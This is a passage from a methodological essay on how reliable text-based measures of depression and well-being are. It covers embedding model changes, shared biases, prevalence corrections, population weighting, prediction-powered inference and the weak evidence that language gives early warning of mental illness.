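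Suppose an old model places a gloomy diary entry at (0.1, 0.9) and a neutral text at (0.9, 0.1), and a supervised model scores texts with the weights (0, 10). The diary scores 9 and the neutral text 1. A new model rotates both texts by 90 degrees, to (−0.9, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9). The cosine between them is still .22, but the old weights now give the diary 1 and the neutral text 9. Refitting the weights to the new model, as (−10, 0), would restore the original scores.

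Real models differ by more than a rotation because their makers train them on different data and often in different ways. Google's *Embeddings* documentation describes the spaces of gemini-embedding-001 and its successor, gemini-embedding-2, as incompatible and tells users to re-embed all their data. Both models produce 3,072 numbers by default, so a depression model fitted to the old embeddings would run on the new ones without an error and return meaningless scores.

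Researchers who switch to a new language model must therefore refit any supervised model on texts whose writers also filled in a questionnaire. A construct vector is easier to replace because they only have to embed the questionnaire items again. But the new cosine similarities will have a different average and spread, so old cutoffs no longer apply.

Researchers then have to check that the new scores agree with the old ones in level as well as in rank. Li and colleagues treat stability as a precondition for validity. If three people scored 4, 9 and 14 before the change and 7, 12 and 17 after it, the correlation is 1, but the second person has crossed a cutoff of 10 without becoming more depressed. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when all the scores shift by the same amount. The comparison should also include every group whose scores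 researchers intend to use, because a new model may have a different baseline for one dialect or a flatter slope for one language.

There is little evidence on how stable scores remain, and most of it concerns other constructs. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) scored 518 texts for commitment to a goal with five set-ups that varied the embedding method, its settings or the amount of training text. Rank correlations with human ratings stayed between .86 and .89. That is encouraging, but the study used older embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every context, and a rank correlation can't detect whether scores rose or fell overall.

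Scores from two model versions can also be similarly accurate but depend on different features of the text. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examined how raters' race affects their judgements of hate speech and repeated the analysis with a second embedding model. The effect was almost the same size with both models, but it was tied to different kinds of language in each. Two versions of a depression score that rely on different cues might likewise match the PHQ-9 equally well in one sample but not in another.

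Formal invariance tests can also compare models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had language models answer questionnaires as simulated people and found between 0 and 23 items that worked differently, depending on the pair of models and how much information the models had about each person. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of depression scores that successive versions of a model compute from real people's text.

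Such a test needs access to the old model, which companies often withdraw. Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026) lists three embedding models that stopped working on 4 April 2026. OpenAI will shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o, which Ma and colleagues used to rate stories, on 14 January 2027, three months after announcing it, and its speech-to-text model whisper-1 in February. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and the new model before switching, which a clinic can do only while both are available.

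*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls unannounced model updates the greatest threat to reproducing results obtained by prompting. It recommends specifying the exact model version and measuring reliability before validity. Researchers who download a model and run it themselves can keep using the same version. Gu and colleagues could test their scores 41 months after collecting the first answers because they had frozen the models.

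A clinic that has already switched models and no longer has the old texts can try converting between the two models' embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a small model that learns to convert new embeddings into approximations of the old ones, so that software built for the old model keeps working. In search tasks, such converters recover 95 to 99 per cent of the accuracy of embedding everything again. But when *When the Bill Falls* (2026) compared them with keeping the old model, they did better for only one of 15 pairs of models, which were two sizes from the same family. Researchers haven't established whether depression scores would lose as much accuracy, but a clinic that can still run its old model has little reason to convert.

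## Does averaging over many people remove the errors?

If a score starts too high for one dialect, it is too high for everyone who writes in that dialect, and averaging thousands of them doesn't help. Averaging removes only the errors that vary at random from person to person. If $\sigma$ is the typical random error for one person and $B$ is an error that everybody in the county shares, the typical error of an average over $n$ people is

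$$\sqrt{B^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a text score estimates each person's PHQ-9 total with a typical random error of 5 points and is also 1 point too high for everyone. The typical error is then 5.1 points for one person, 1.06 for an average of 200 people and 1.00 for an average of 20,000. Averaging over more than a few hundred people hardly reduces the error further, because the 1-point error they share remains.

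The usual reliability check can't detect the shared error. When researchers split a county's users into two halves and compare the averages, both averages are 1 point too high, so they still agree. The tweet-based county scores would have reached their reliability of .9 whether $B$ was 0 or 5.

A shared error that is the same everywhere does little harm in comparisons, because it cancels when one county's average is subtracted from another's. Shared errors do harm when they differ between places or change over time. For example, the emotion model SpanEmo falsely detects anger in 25 per cent of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60 per cent of those in African American Vernacular English. In a county where 40 per cent of the non-angry tweets are in African American Vernacular English, it would flag 39 per cent of all non-angry tweets as angry, and collecting more tweets would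 not lower that to 25 per cent.

### Counting cases with an imperfect classifier

The same problem affects estimates of how many people are ill. Suppose a classifier has sensitivity and specificity of .75, and 8 per cent of a population has depression. Of 1,000 people, 80 are depressed and the classifier flags 60 of them. It also flags 230 of the 920 others, so it flags 29 per cent of the population, more than three times the true prevalence.

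If researchers know the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), they can work backwards from the flagged share $p$ to the true prevalence $\theta$. The flagged share is the sum of true and false positives, and solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p=\mathrm{Se}\,\theta+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\theta),\qquad \theta=\frac{p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

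Here it gives (.29 + .75 − 1)/(.75 + .75 − 1) = .04/.50 = 8 per cent, which is correct. But it works only if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are still what researchers measured. The table shows what happens if the specificity changes and researchers still assume .75.

| Actual specificity | True prevalence | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | 8% | 24.4% | −1.2% |
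| .75 | 8% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
| .70 | 8% | 33.6% | 17.2% |

If specificity falls by five points, the estimated prevalence doubles even though no more people are ill. Something similar probably happened to Google Flu Trends in 2013, when searches by healthy people worried about bird flu would have lowered its specificity. If specificity rises by five points, the estimated prevalence becomes negative, so researchers can at least see that something is wrong.

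The correction magnifies such errors because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. J is .50 in this example, so every error in the flagged share doubles. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this for language models that grade other models' answers. When the grader was more accurate for one model than for another, a correction that assumed equal accuracy could reverse their ranking and still look precise. In some simulations, it did worse than no correction.

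The same can happen with two towns. Suppose 12 per cent of people are depressed in Easton and 8 per cent in Weston, but the classifier's specificity is .75 in Easton and .70 in Weston, where people swear more. It flags 31 per cent in Easton and 33.6 per cent in Weston, so Weston, the healthier town, looks worse by 2.6 points. Correcting both figures with a specificity of .75 gives 12 and 17.2 per cent, which doubles the gap to 5.2 points.

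Researchers also have to estimate the specificity, usually from a small group. If they measure it on 200 well people, the corrected 8 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points, however many millions of tweets they collect. They would need about 24,000 well people to reduce the margin to 1 point. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounted for this uncertainty in an evaluation of AI systems and found that the difference between two conditions could be from −15 to +20 percentage points.

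### Rare states and OpenAI's estimates

False positives matter most when the thing being counted is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to banned content. If one view in 1,000 goes to such content and the labelling model wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of what it flags is harmless, and the count nearly doubles. By contrast, missing a tenth of the banned views would lower the count by at most a tenth. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until it has rerun the labelling model on the same items and human experts have checked the flagged items that affect the estimate most.

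The best-known count of rare psychological states comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users claimed by OpenAI's chief executive and got 560,000 people. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for the second figure. Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI was counting signs in conversations, regardless of why people were using ChatGPT.

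OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers significantly. It also acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. But it doesn't report the system's sensitivity or specificity, or whether it corrected the estimates for false positives. If it didn't, the 0.07 per cent is compatible with very different numbers of people:

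| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Users who really show signs |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | 100% | 1.1 million |
| .80 | 99.95% | 200,000 |
| Any | 99.93% | None |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that a specificity that would be excellent in a clinic is too low here. Counting users instead of messages raises the error rate further. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and each user sends 50 messages a week, a false alarm on one message in 100,000 wrongly flags about 0.05 per cent of users each week.

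The estimates still give a rough indication that such conversations happen on a large scale, but they are a poor basis for tracking trends. OpenAI expects to keep refining its definitions and methods and says later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A rise could also come from a change in who uses ChatGPT.

### Who is missing from the text

Most public-health research of this kind relies on social media, which was the main source of data in the 83 studies that Villanueva-Miranda, Xie and Xiao (2025) reviewed in *Sentiment analysis in public health*. Such data leave out people who don't post and, usually, people who post in a language the researchers didn't analyse.

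Weighting partly corrects this. Suppose 30 per cent of a county's residents are over 60 but only 10 of its 200 Twitter users are. Researchers can give each older user a weight of 6 and each younger user a weight of about 0.74, so that the two groups count in the right proportions. But the average then depends heavily on ten people. A standard formula for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 86, so the 200 users provide about as much precision as 86 unweighted ones. A county can therefore meet a standard of 200 users and still have a noisy score.

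Weighting can't make the ten older users resemble the older people who never tweet. If older users average 4 points on the PHQ-9 and other older residents average 7, the weighted score counts every older resident as a 4. Weighting also fails when depression itself affects who posts. If 10 of 100 users score 20 and the rest score 5, the average is 6.5. If six of those ten then become too ill to post, the average among the remaining users falls to 5.6, and the county seems to be recovering.

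*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared tweets from 1,208 American counties with 1.73 million answers to Gallup's well-being survey. The Twitter users were younger and more urban than the population, and Gallup's respondents were older and wealthier. Weighting both samples by age, gender, income and education changed the correlations between them by no more than .10, so the mix of ages and incomes was probably not the main source of error. The test can't show whether users differ from non-users of the same age and income. Jaidka and colleagues cite a study of women aged 53 to 70 in which users and non-users had very similar social and psychological profiles, which is reassuring at least for women of that age.

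### A link between people can reverse between places

A marker that works for individuals may fail when researchers compare places, or rank them in the wrong order. Suppose three people live in each of two counties.

| County | Positive words (% of each person's text) | Life satisfaction (0–10) | County averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7 | 7% and 6 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 4% and 8 |

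In both counties, people who use more positive words are more satisfied. But county A uses more positive words on average and is less satisfied, so a researcher who has only the averages would wrongly conclude that people who use more positive words are less satisfied. Something else that differs between the counties, such as income or local slang, affects both average word use and average satisfaction.

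Jaidka and colleagues found this pattern with LIWC's list of positive words. Among 2,321 Facebook users, people who used more of the words were very slightly more satisfied with their lives (r = .04), but across the counties the correlation was −.21. Much of the reversal came from "lol", "love" and "good". These made up about a quarter of the positive words counted, and people used them more in poorer counties. Removing three words from the list changed its correlation with county happiness from −.13 to .13.

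The lists of negative words did better, since their correlations had the expected sign. That is encouraging for depression scores, which rely heavily on such words. But none of the methods predicted a county's level of worry well, even though anxiety scores from tweets correlated with the country's weekly level of worry in 2020 (r = .67). So a score may follow changes over time and still rank places badly.

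The models that Jaidka and colleagues trained on Gallup's county results did best, with correlations of .51 to .64, but they had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data they were predicting. Such models can also learn that words like "mortgages" and "taxes" go with higher well-being, because people in prosperous counties use them more. A county's life satisfaction correlated at .59 with its income and education, and controlling for those two weakened most of the links between language and well-being, though some models still explained part of the differences in happiness. Because a county's wealth changes slowly, a model that detects prosperity can rank counties correctly but miss a terrible month in one of them.

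### When the text changes but the mood does not

Tracking a place over time removes errors caused by its fixed features, such as local slang, but the mix of accounts producing the text also changes. If contented users leave a platform faster than unhappy ones, the average distress score rises even though nobody feels worse. Automated accounts add text with no person behind it. Averaging by account makes a bot that posts all day count no more than any other account, but it doesn't correct for large numbers of bots.

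Words also change their meaning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, "positive" often referred to a test result, and "isolation" to a rule rather than a feeling. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (2022) uses mental health during the pandemic as a test case and reports that little is known about how such shifts affect long-term trends. The effect may be small in calmer times. Jaidka and colleagues used models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 to predict well-being in 2015 and 2016, and accuracy fell only slightly.

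Writing with AI is a newer source of drift. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran an AI detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. It placed 23.2 per cent in its most AI-like category. It also placed 6.6 per cent of posts from before ChatGPT's release there, which must be false positives. If the false-positive rate on human writing has stayed the same, the detector's specificity is .934, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimate that about 18 per cent of the recent posts are AI-generated with perfect sensitivity, or about 23 per cent with a sensitivity of .80.

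The share of AI-written text varies greatly between platforms. Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, flagged 41 per cent of LinkedIn posts over 250 words but judged 98 per cent of Reddit replies to be human, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. On the wider web, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the sampled pages published since ChatGPT's release (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*).

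AI-generated text may be less common in the communities that matter most for depression research. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 51 Reddit communities and found that AI text was rare overall. It peaked at 8.5 per cent of tested comments in a forum for teenagers, but was minimal in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. The study deliberately counted only near-certain cases and skipped comments shorter than about 200 words, so it would have missed most light AI editing. Its data cover only 2022 to 2024.

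How much chatbot use distorts a psychological score depends on how the chatbot changes the text. Suppose a depressed group averages 6 points, and polishing a post with a chatbot lowers its score to 4. If a quarter of the posts are polished this way, the group's average falls to 5.5. On LinkedIn, going from the lowest to the highest AI score was associated with a drop in positivity of only 0.04 standard deviations. But people seldom write about despair on LinkedIn, and a chatbot may alter a desperate message much more than a job announcement.

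AI use also differs by country. Wu and colleagues found higher AI scores among authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, so the error from AI use could differ between places as well as over time. Some of the difference for Brazil may come from the detector handling Portuguese differently.

These possibilities make small trends hard to interpret. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* tracked monthly risk scores in several Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. The scores were mostly stable and rose moderately in the first half of 2025. The study suggests that social conditions may explain the rise but acknowledges that it can't establish the cause. New members or a change in how people write could also have caused it. Averages over many posts are stable even when the model measures the wrong thing, so the scores'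 stability doesn't show that they are valid, though the study treats it as a sign that the model isn't responding to noise.

### Joining model scores to a small survey

The best remedy is to measure the error directly. Researchers score everyone's text, give a questionnaire to a random sample of the same people, and use the sample to find out how far off the scores are on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the general method. If $f$ is the model's score and $Y$ the questionnaire score, the estimate for $N$ scored people and $n$ surveyed people is

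$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

Suppose the model's average for 100,000 users is 7.4 points. The 400 surveyed users have an average model score of 7.6 and an average PHQ-9 score of 6.1, so the model is 1.5 points too high. The corrected estimate is 7.4 − 1.5 = 5.9. This correction doesn't require knowing why the model was too high or assuming that its error is the same as last year, because the survey measures the current error.

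The margin of error (95 per cent) is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The second term almost disappears when $N$ is large, so precision depends on how much the model's errors vary among the surveyed people. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6, a survey of 400 people gives a margin of 0.59 on its own. With a well-calibrated score that correlates with the PHQ-9 at $r$, the number of answers needed for that margin is multiplied by $1-r^2$. At the .66 that Gu and colleagues got from paragraphs about depression, 226 answers would give the same margin. At the .39 reported for Facebook posts, it would take 339, so ordinary social media text replaces only about 15 per cent of the survey.

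Poor scores can widen the margin of error. If the Facebook score had the same spread as the PHQ-9, its errors would vary more than the PHQ-9 itself, and the margin would grow to 0.65. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the model's contribution by λ. The estimate becomes the survey average plus λ times the gap between the model's average for everyone and its average for the surveyed people. The method chooses λ from the data, so a useless model gets a weight near 0 and the estimate stays close to the survey average.

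Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on problems such as classifying galaxies and measuring deforestation. When they treated the predictions as true values, the confidence interval missed the right answer in every case. Their method, which combines the predictions with hand labels, captured the right answer with fewer labelled examples than using labels alone. It needed 189 labelled galaxies instead of 449, though the reduction was smaller elsewhere, such as 764 examples instead of 900 for gene expression.

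Text research has the same weakness. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses using uncorrected language-model labels reported effects that weren't there in 30 to 38 per cent of cases, against an accepted rate of 5 per cent. One correction method restored the accepted rate with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors.

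The guarantee depends on the surveyed people being a random sample of those whose text the model scores. People who agree to fill in a questionnaire and share their account may differ from those who refuse, and the survey can't correct for people who never post. The survey also has to be current. Angelopoulos and colleagues have a version of the method for changing populations, which they used to count plankton in 2014 with labels from 2013. It allows the proportion of plankton to change but assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same. For depression, that assumption fails when specificity falls from .75 to .70.

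The need for fresh answers limits the method's use for weekly county scores. If the roughly 4,600 people who answered Gallup's 2020 panel each week had filled in the PHQ-9, the national average would have had a margin of error of about 0.17 points, small enough to detect a nationwide drift in the model. A single county, with an average of 8.75 answers a week, would have had a margin of 4 points from the survey alone and about 3.7 with Facebook-quality scores added. Pooling a year of answers would reduce the county margin to roughly half a point, but the correction would then be an average for the year and could miss an error that lasted only a few weeks.

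## Can language markers give early warning?

Many researchers hope that language can show how people will feel as well as how they feel now. A language score gives early warning only if it comes before an illness begins or worsens and adds information beyond the person's current symptoms. If a woman writes despairing messages in March and is diagnosed with depression in June, she may already have been depressed when she wrote them. County scores that jump in the week of a major event don't qualify as early warnings because they react to the event.

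A model may predict a first illness, a relapse, worsening symptoms or a poor response to treatment, and one that is good at one of these may be useless for another. *In their own words*, a set of 2026 case studies of teenagers' phone language before suicide-related hospital stays, points out that research has mostly asked who is at risk, but clinicians also need to know when they are at risk, because suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within a day.

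### What present symptoms already predict

Suppose a language score correlates at .7 with today's questionnaire score, which correlates at .6 with the questionnaire score three months later. If language is related to later symptoms only through present ones, the language score will still correlate with the later questionnaire score at .7 × .6 = .42. That could look like early warning, even though the language score adds nothing to a prediction made from today's questionnaire score.

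To look for foresight, researchers put both scores into one regression. If $r_{L1}$ is the correlation of language with later symptoms, $r_{L0}$ its correlation with present symptoms and $r_{01}$ the correlation between present and later symptoms, the standardised weight of the language score is

$$\beta_L=\frac{r_{L1}-r_{L0}\,r_{01}}{1-r_{L0}^2}$$

If the language score correlated with later symptoms at .42, its weight would be zero. If it correlated at .50, its weight would be .08/.51, or about .16, and the two scores together would explain 37 per cent of the variation in later symptoms, against 36 per cent for the questionnaire alone.

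Even a gain of that size doesn't necessarily mean that language gives early warning, because questionnaires measure a person's present state with some error. If the questionnaire's reliability is .85, a language score that reflects only that present state would correlate with later symptoms at .42/.85 = .49, and its weight would be about .15. Such a score would improve prediction only by measuring the same state a second time, and a second questionnaire a few days after the first might help just as much.

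*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* comes closer to a proper test than most studies. According to Neuroscience News, 467 people in two studies answered neutral questions about topics such as their mood, motivation and sleep, and filled in the PHQ-9 at the time and again three weeks later. The emotional tone of the answers, as rated by human readers, predicted the change in depression after the researchers adjusted for current symptoms and mood. Ratings from a prompted language model predicted the change equally well. Adjusting for mood as well as symptoms reduces the second-reading problem but doesn't remove it. The studies measured small changes over three weeks, so they can't show whether tone predicts the start of an illness.

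A simple question about mood can add considerably to predictions based on language. *Using natural language from a smartphone pregnancy app to identify maternal depression* describes a model that forecast moderate to severe symptoms over the next 30 days from what users typed, their demographic details and their medical history. On test data it reached an AUC of .72. Adding users' answers to "How is your mood today?", on a scale from 1 to 5, raised this to .84. For the next 60 days, the figures were .69 and .81. These comparisons measure how much the mood rating adds to a model that already uses language, but a claim that language gives early warning needs evidence that it improves on the mood rating.

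### Children's interviews, up to six years ahead

The longest forecast comes from Chase Antonacci, Ian Gotlib and their colleagues at Stanford, published in *Nature Mental Health* in July 2026. They used recorded interviews in which 204 children aged 9 to 13 talked about stressful events. Experts had rated the severity of each child's stress as a single number, but Antonacci told Stanford University (2026) that this rating lost much of the richness of the interviews.

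The researchers used four methods of language analysis, including LIWC word counts and transformer embeddings, to try to predict the children's mental health four or six years later. According to NIH's *A child’s language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026), none of the children had a diagnosis at the time of the interview, so the study was trying to forecast new illness, which few studies in this field do.

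How the children spoke was more predictive than what they described. Those at higher risk used more function words, such as prepositions, more expressions of absolute certainty and more first-person singular pronouns. Accounts of being punched or choked, or of a whole school turning against the child, were associated with later illness, while accounts of sports, school clubs and therapists were associated with better outcomes. NIH writes that stories of violence and exclusion "steered children" towards illness, but the study can't establish cause. A child who mentions a therapist, for example, may have parents who notice trouble early and can get help.

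The abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Analyze Children's Speech to Predict Future Mental Health* states that language explained more than twice as much variance as traditional, human-rated risk factors. The accompanying article calls the models "very accurate", but that doesn't follow, because both shares could be small. If the human-rated factors explained 4 per cent of the variation in later symptoms, language would need to explain only a little over 8 per cent to support the abstract's claim.

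The larger weakness is that the researchers compared language with demographic information and stress ratings, but not with current symptoms. The stress ratings measure how bad a child's experiences were, not how the child was coping. An 11-year-old without a diagnosis may still sleep badly, worry constantly and avoid friends. If such children also talk about themselves more, a short symptom questionnaire might have predicted their illness as well as the recording did. In *Prediction of mental health risk in adolescents* (2025), a neural network trained on current symptoms reached an AUC of .84 in forecasting which of more than 11,000 children would move into the highest-risk group within a year. The two studies predict different outcomes over different time spans, so their results aren't directly comparable, but this one shows how well current symptoms can predict later risk.

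Age may also explain some of the pattern. A 13-year-old usually speaks in more complex sentences than a 9-year-old and is closer to the age at which depression becomes common. The demographic comparison only partly addresses this, because the models could combine age-related speech with other signals. The evidence so far comes from one group of 204 children, and Gotlib says the next step is to test the models on a larger dataset.

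### Teenagers' phones: relapse and mood

People type on their phones every day, so researchers can forecast over shorter periods. *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention* followed teenagers with and without past depression for 12 months and counted the words they typed on their own phones. Among those who had recovered from depression, teenagers who used "I", "me" and "my" more were more likely to have a new episode. Everyone in that group had been depressed before, so past depression alone can't explain the difference. But this forecasts relapse rather than a first episode, and recovered patients still differ in how many symptoms remain, which could explain the result. Rai and colleagues found that use of "I" rose with depression only among White Facebook users, so the marker may not work for every teenager.

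Researchers at Columbia University have used large language models instead of word counts, and over a much shorter period. *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2026) reports that the models can analyse teenagers' smartphone data and predict depressed moods within days. The team, led by Isaac Treves, is developing an app that would then nudge teenagers towards more positive thoughts. Predicting a depressed mood on a given day is a much more modest goal than predicting a depressive disorder, but it is more useful for an app that has to choose when to intervene.

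Mood forecasts should be compared with the simple prediction that tomorrow will be like today. If a teenager has a low mood on one day in five, and half of those low days follow another low day, this rule correctly predicts half of all low days without using any language data. To show that a model can forecast the emergence of low mood, researchers have to count only the low days that follow good ones.

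A model can also appear to predict when teenagers will be unhappy when it only identifies which ones usually are. Suppose Anna has a low mood on six days out of ten and Ben on one. A model that gives Anna the same high score every day and Ben the same low one reaches an AUC of .77 over all 20 days, but it can't distinguish either person's bad days from their good ones. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy within each person. *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* reports that, in 108 people, the models' ratings of diary entries rose and fell with each person's own depression reports from the same day (r = .45). This result doesn't show whether the ratings can predict later moods.

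Repeated smartphone surveys can also give early warning. *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (Harvard FAS, 2026) describes how the psychologist Matthew Nock's team surveyed high-risk adults and teenagers. Their method forecast 75 per cent of suicide attempts and 87 per cent of suicide-related crises in the week before they occurred. Those percentages don't include false alarms, which matter greatly when events are rare, but any language model for suicide risk should now be compared with surveys like these.

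### Emotion patterns in teletherapy

In *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes*, Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues (2026) studied response to treatment in a far larger sample. They analysed the messages that 12,043 Americans with moderate to severe symptoms exchanged with therapists on the Talkspace platform over 12 weeks. The patients filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 about every three weeks.

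A small transformer, already trained to recognise emotions, gave each of a patient's turns in the conversation seven numbers between 0 and 1, for anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral tone, sadness and surprise. Brindle and colleagues then fitted a model of how these numbers change over time:

$$x_k=(I+\Delta_k A)\,x_{k-1}+w_k,\qquad y_k=C\,x_k+v_k$$

Here $y_k$ holds the seven emotion scores for turn $k$, and $x_k$ is a hidden state that changes from one turn to the next. $\Delta_k$ is the time between turns, so the model can handle patients who write at irregular intervals. $A$ describes how the parts of the hidden state affect one another, $C$ turns that state into emotion scores, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random noise. The method sorts patients into groups, fits a separate version of the model to each group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

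Brindle and colleagues chose to use two groups for simplicity. The larger group expressed more joy, and the smaller one more anger and disgust. In the smaller group, sadness and fear also had more influence on the emotions that followed, which Brindle and colleagues interpret as inflexibility. They named the groups "improving" and "non-response" after comparing their outcomes. The table converts their odds ratios into approximate percentages, ignoring the adjustment for age, gender and education.

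| Outcome over 12 weeks | "Improving" group (8,230) | "Non-response" group (3,813) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression worsened by 5 points or more | 19.7% | 21.6% |
| Anxiety worsened by 5 points or more | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Clinically significant improvement in depression | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| Clinically significant improvement in anxiety | 38.4% | 36.3% |

The group names are much stronger than these differences justify. If a clinic flagged everyone in the "non-response" group, it would catch about 34 per cent of the patients whose depression worsened and wrongly flag about 31 per cent of the others. By the end of treatment, the groups didn't differ significantly on any of the 16 questionnaire items that Brindle and colleagues compared.

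The study also isn't a forecast, because Brindle and colleagues formed the groups using language from the same 12 weeks in which the patients improved or got worse. Some of that language therefore came after the change it was supposed to predict. They used all the patients to form the groups, leaving none for testing. They also didn't adjust for starting symptoms, although the "improving" patients began with more worry and the others with more irritability and feelings of worthlessness. The sample is large enough to form the groups from the first three weeks of messages in half the patients and forecast week 12 in the other half.

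In the "improving" group, the fitted trend for sad language rose from about .18 to .26 over the 12 weeks, more steeply than in the other group. Over the same period, the average PHQ-9 score for the whole sample fell from 13.6 to 8.5. Patients may write more openly about sadness as they come to trust a therapist. A monitoring system that treated more sad language as a sign of worsening could therefore flag people who were recovering.

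### Speech before psychosis

Research on psychosis produced the most striking early claim. Clinicians can use mild symptoms, such as unusual suspicion, to identify young people at high risk of psychosis, but most of them never develop it. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (2015) followed 34 such people for up to two and a half years, and five developed psychosis. The researchers used Latent Semantic Analysis to measure how similar in meaning each phrase in a baseline interview was to the one before. They also measured phrase length and the use of words such as "which".

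A model using these features correctly identified all five with no false alarms, and did better than a classification based on clinical interviews. The researchers cross-validated it by leaving out one person at a time. The model forecast new illness, but the speech features also correlated with the early symptoms, so they partly reflected problems that were already present. Identifying five out of five is also compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 48 per cent.

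In 2018 Cheryl Corcoran and colleagues built a new speech model on a second high-risk group. It was 83 per cent accurate on that group and 79 per cent accurate on the original one. This is encouraging evidence that the model transfers, but accuracy is a poor measure here because predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been right for 29 of the 34 people in the original group, or 85 per cent.

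### How competitions score change over time

CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, set a related problem as its 2022 shared task. Competing teams received Reddit users' posts in chronological order and had to mark where a user's mood switched suddenly or escalated gradually. The organisers compared the results with human annotators' labels.

One of the measures compares the true and predicted stretches of posts by dividing the number of posts in both by the number in either. If a user's mood escalates over posts 5 to 8 and a model marks posts 7 to 10, the stretches share two posts out of six, for a score of .33. A model that marks posts 3 to 6 also scores .33, so being two posts late scores the same as being two posts early, although only the early prediction could have given a warning. The teams also had whole timelines, so a model could use later posts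 to label earlier ones.

The CLPsych 2025 shared task moved further towards describing a person's state (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*). Teams had to find passages that showed helpful or harmful states, score the well-being in each post from 1 to 10, summarise single posts, and summarise how a whole timeline developed (CLPsych, 2025, *The 10th Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology*). Fourteen teams finished, using methods that ranged from traditional machine learning to prompted language models.

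The organisers scored the well-being predictions by average squared error, which can rank a model that misses a change above one that captures it. Suppose a person's true scores are 7, 7, 7 and 3. A model that predicts 6 every time has an average squared error of 3. A model that predicts 9, 9, 9 and 5 captures the drop exactly but is always 2 points too high, so its error is 4 and it ranks lower.

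For 2026, CLPsych asked teams to identify what leads up to a change, using a framework that divides a person's state into affect, behaviour, cognition and desire. This is closer to early warning, but working backwards from known changes leaves out the times when the same signs appeared and no change followed. If posts about sleeplessness precede 8 of 10 downturns but also 80 ordinary weeks, an alarm triggered by such posts will be right 1 time in 11.

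### What a convincing study would look like

Researchers would first fix the scoring rule and cutoff, and register both before anyone's outcome is known. Gu et al. and Wiebel et al. froze their models this way, but mainly to estimate people's present state. For a forecast, researchers would also have to state how far ahead the warning should come, because a model that succeeds only on the day before a crisis is little help to a clinic with a three-week waiting list.

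The study would need to interview people at the start to exclude those who already have the condition, and it would count only new cases. That requires a large sample. If 6 per cent of 1,000 healthy people become depressed within a year, the researchers have 60 cases, and an AUC of .75 has a margin of error of about ±.07. A small advantage over a questionnaire would be hard to detect even with 1,000 people.

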